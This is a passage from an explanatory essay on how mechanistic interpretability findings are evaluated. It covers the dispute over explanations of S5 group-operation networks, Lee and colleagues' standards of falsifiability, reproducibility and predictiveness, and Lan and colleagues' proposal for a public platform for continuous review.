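Defenders of benchmarks usually reply to critics that weak explanations survive when new work doesn't have to beat earlier results. Furman thinks this has happened repeatedly in interpretability, and Wu and colleagues blame poor evaluation for the conflict between two explanations of group operations. Reviewers had no standard test that would have exposed the gaps in either one. One group found the problem because it chose to repeat another's work, and a third group then worked out what each had got right.

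The reply supports testing more strongly than it supports leaderboards. Weak baselines persisted in document retrieval despite a standard score. The test that best separated the explanations of S₅ networks was one that Wu and colleagues adapted to that problem, with a different proof for each explanation. A leaderboard set up in 2023 would most likely have scored explanations on agreement with the network's outputs, and the two explanations were bound to tie on that measure.

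Lotfi and colleagues object to letting a metric decide what gets published before anyone has checked that it tracks the real goal, but not to measurement itself. They suggest that conferences rank papers by several criteria in parallel and accept the best from each list, so that a paper with a new idea could get in without a benchmark gain. They would also use some randomness to choose between papers of nearly equal merit, and give exploratory work protected funding for a limited time. These measures would help unusual ideas get published and funded, but they wouldn't show which of two published explanations is wrong.

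### Three standards for an explanation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging explanations by standards from the rest of science. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should also be reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism in new runs and on new data, and predictive, meaning that they can use it to predict where a model will fail.

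Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose a neuron is active whenever this happens. It might respond to doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession, or it might respond to men. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man a doctor, both readings fit the data perfectly. Only new sentences, such as one about a female doctor, can distinguish them. The 25 checks and the 4×4 matrices in S₅ networks raised the same problem in a more mathematical form.

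Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide using concepts that experts have named | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show what a model focuses on | No | No | No |
| Probes of a model's activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. SAEs get a "no" because there is evidence that their features depend on the training data. In one case, researchers found a feature for refusing requests in chat data, but it didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

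The standards are sensible, but the table applies them to whole families of methods. A method isn't true or false, and the same probe can support a careful claim in one paper and a careless one in another. Five of the twelve entries are "maybe", as one would expect when rating whole families. The standards work better on individual claims. For example, Chughtai and colleagues' explanation was falsifiable, and parts of it failed. Their finding that neurons specialise in one representation was reproducible, but the matrix multiplication they reported was not.

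Even then, the three standards don't rank explanations that meet them to some degree. Both early accounts of S₅ networks made predictions that came true. A prediction helped decide between them only if it would have failed under the rival explanation, so the standards are of little use until a researcher has a rival in mind. This resembles the problem of weak baselines. An explanation that has only beaten chance may look good until somebody compares it with a serious alternative. Lee and colleagues' standards also leave out whether anyone can do something useful with an explanation, which advocates of actionable interpretability care about most.

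### Continuous public review

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with the dispute over group operations. They see it as a warning that peer review isn't enough, because reviewers assess a paper once, while the evidence about it keeps changing. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed replications, criticisms and partial results too small for a paper. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which earlier findings each claim depends on, so that if a finding failed, people could see which claims were affected.

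Lan and colleagues say that the first two papers were hard to compare because their methods were inconsistent. That is a little misleading, since Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the original experiment. The groups differed in how they analysed the networks and in what evidence they considered sufficient. A guideline requiring authors to name the strongest alternative explanation might have prevented the conflict, but one requiring identical set-ups would not have.

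Tracking dependencies seems the most useful part of the proposal. A public record could have flagged every metric learning paper that relied on the faulty 2016 figures, and it could also keep summaries up to date. In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues described the coset paper as refuting the claim that networks use Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm on every group. That description is fair as far as the algorithm is concerned, but Wu and colleagues had shown seven months earlier that the observation behind the algorithm was sound.

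Other fields have made shared standards work. Lan and colleagues mention the minimum reporting rules for microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once, and a system doctors use to grade medical evidence. They don't want their guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct. Biecek and colleagues want a shared catalogue of findings about individual models, so that people who study a widely used model can start from what others already know about it.

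These proposals come from a fairly small group of researchers. Fazl Barez co-wrote the papers by Lan and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Lotfi and colleagues, so their agreement that current evaluation falls short is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent groups would be.

The larger doubt is whether anyone would use the platform, since few retrieval researchers used the results site that Armstrong's group built. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their platform needs active users, and they hope the field's habit of open discussion on forums and chat servers will attract them. The field does have this habit. Stander and colleagues, for example, thank Chughtai and Neel Nanda, who both co-wrote the paper they were criticising, Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back. But Stander and colleagues also had a new algorithm to publish. If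 they had found only that the matrix multiplication didn't replicate, they would probably have had a much harder time publishing.
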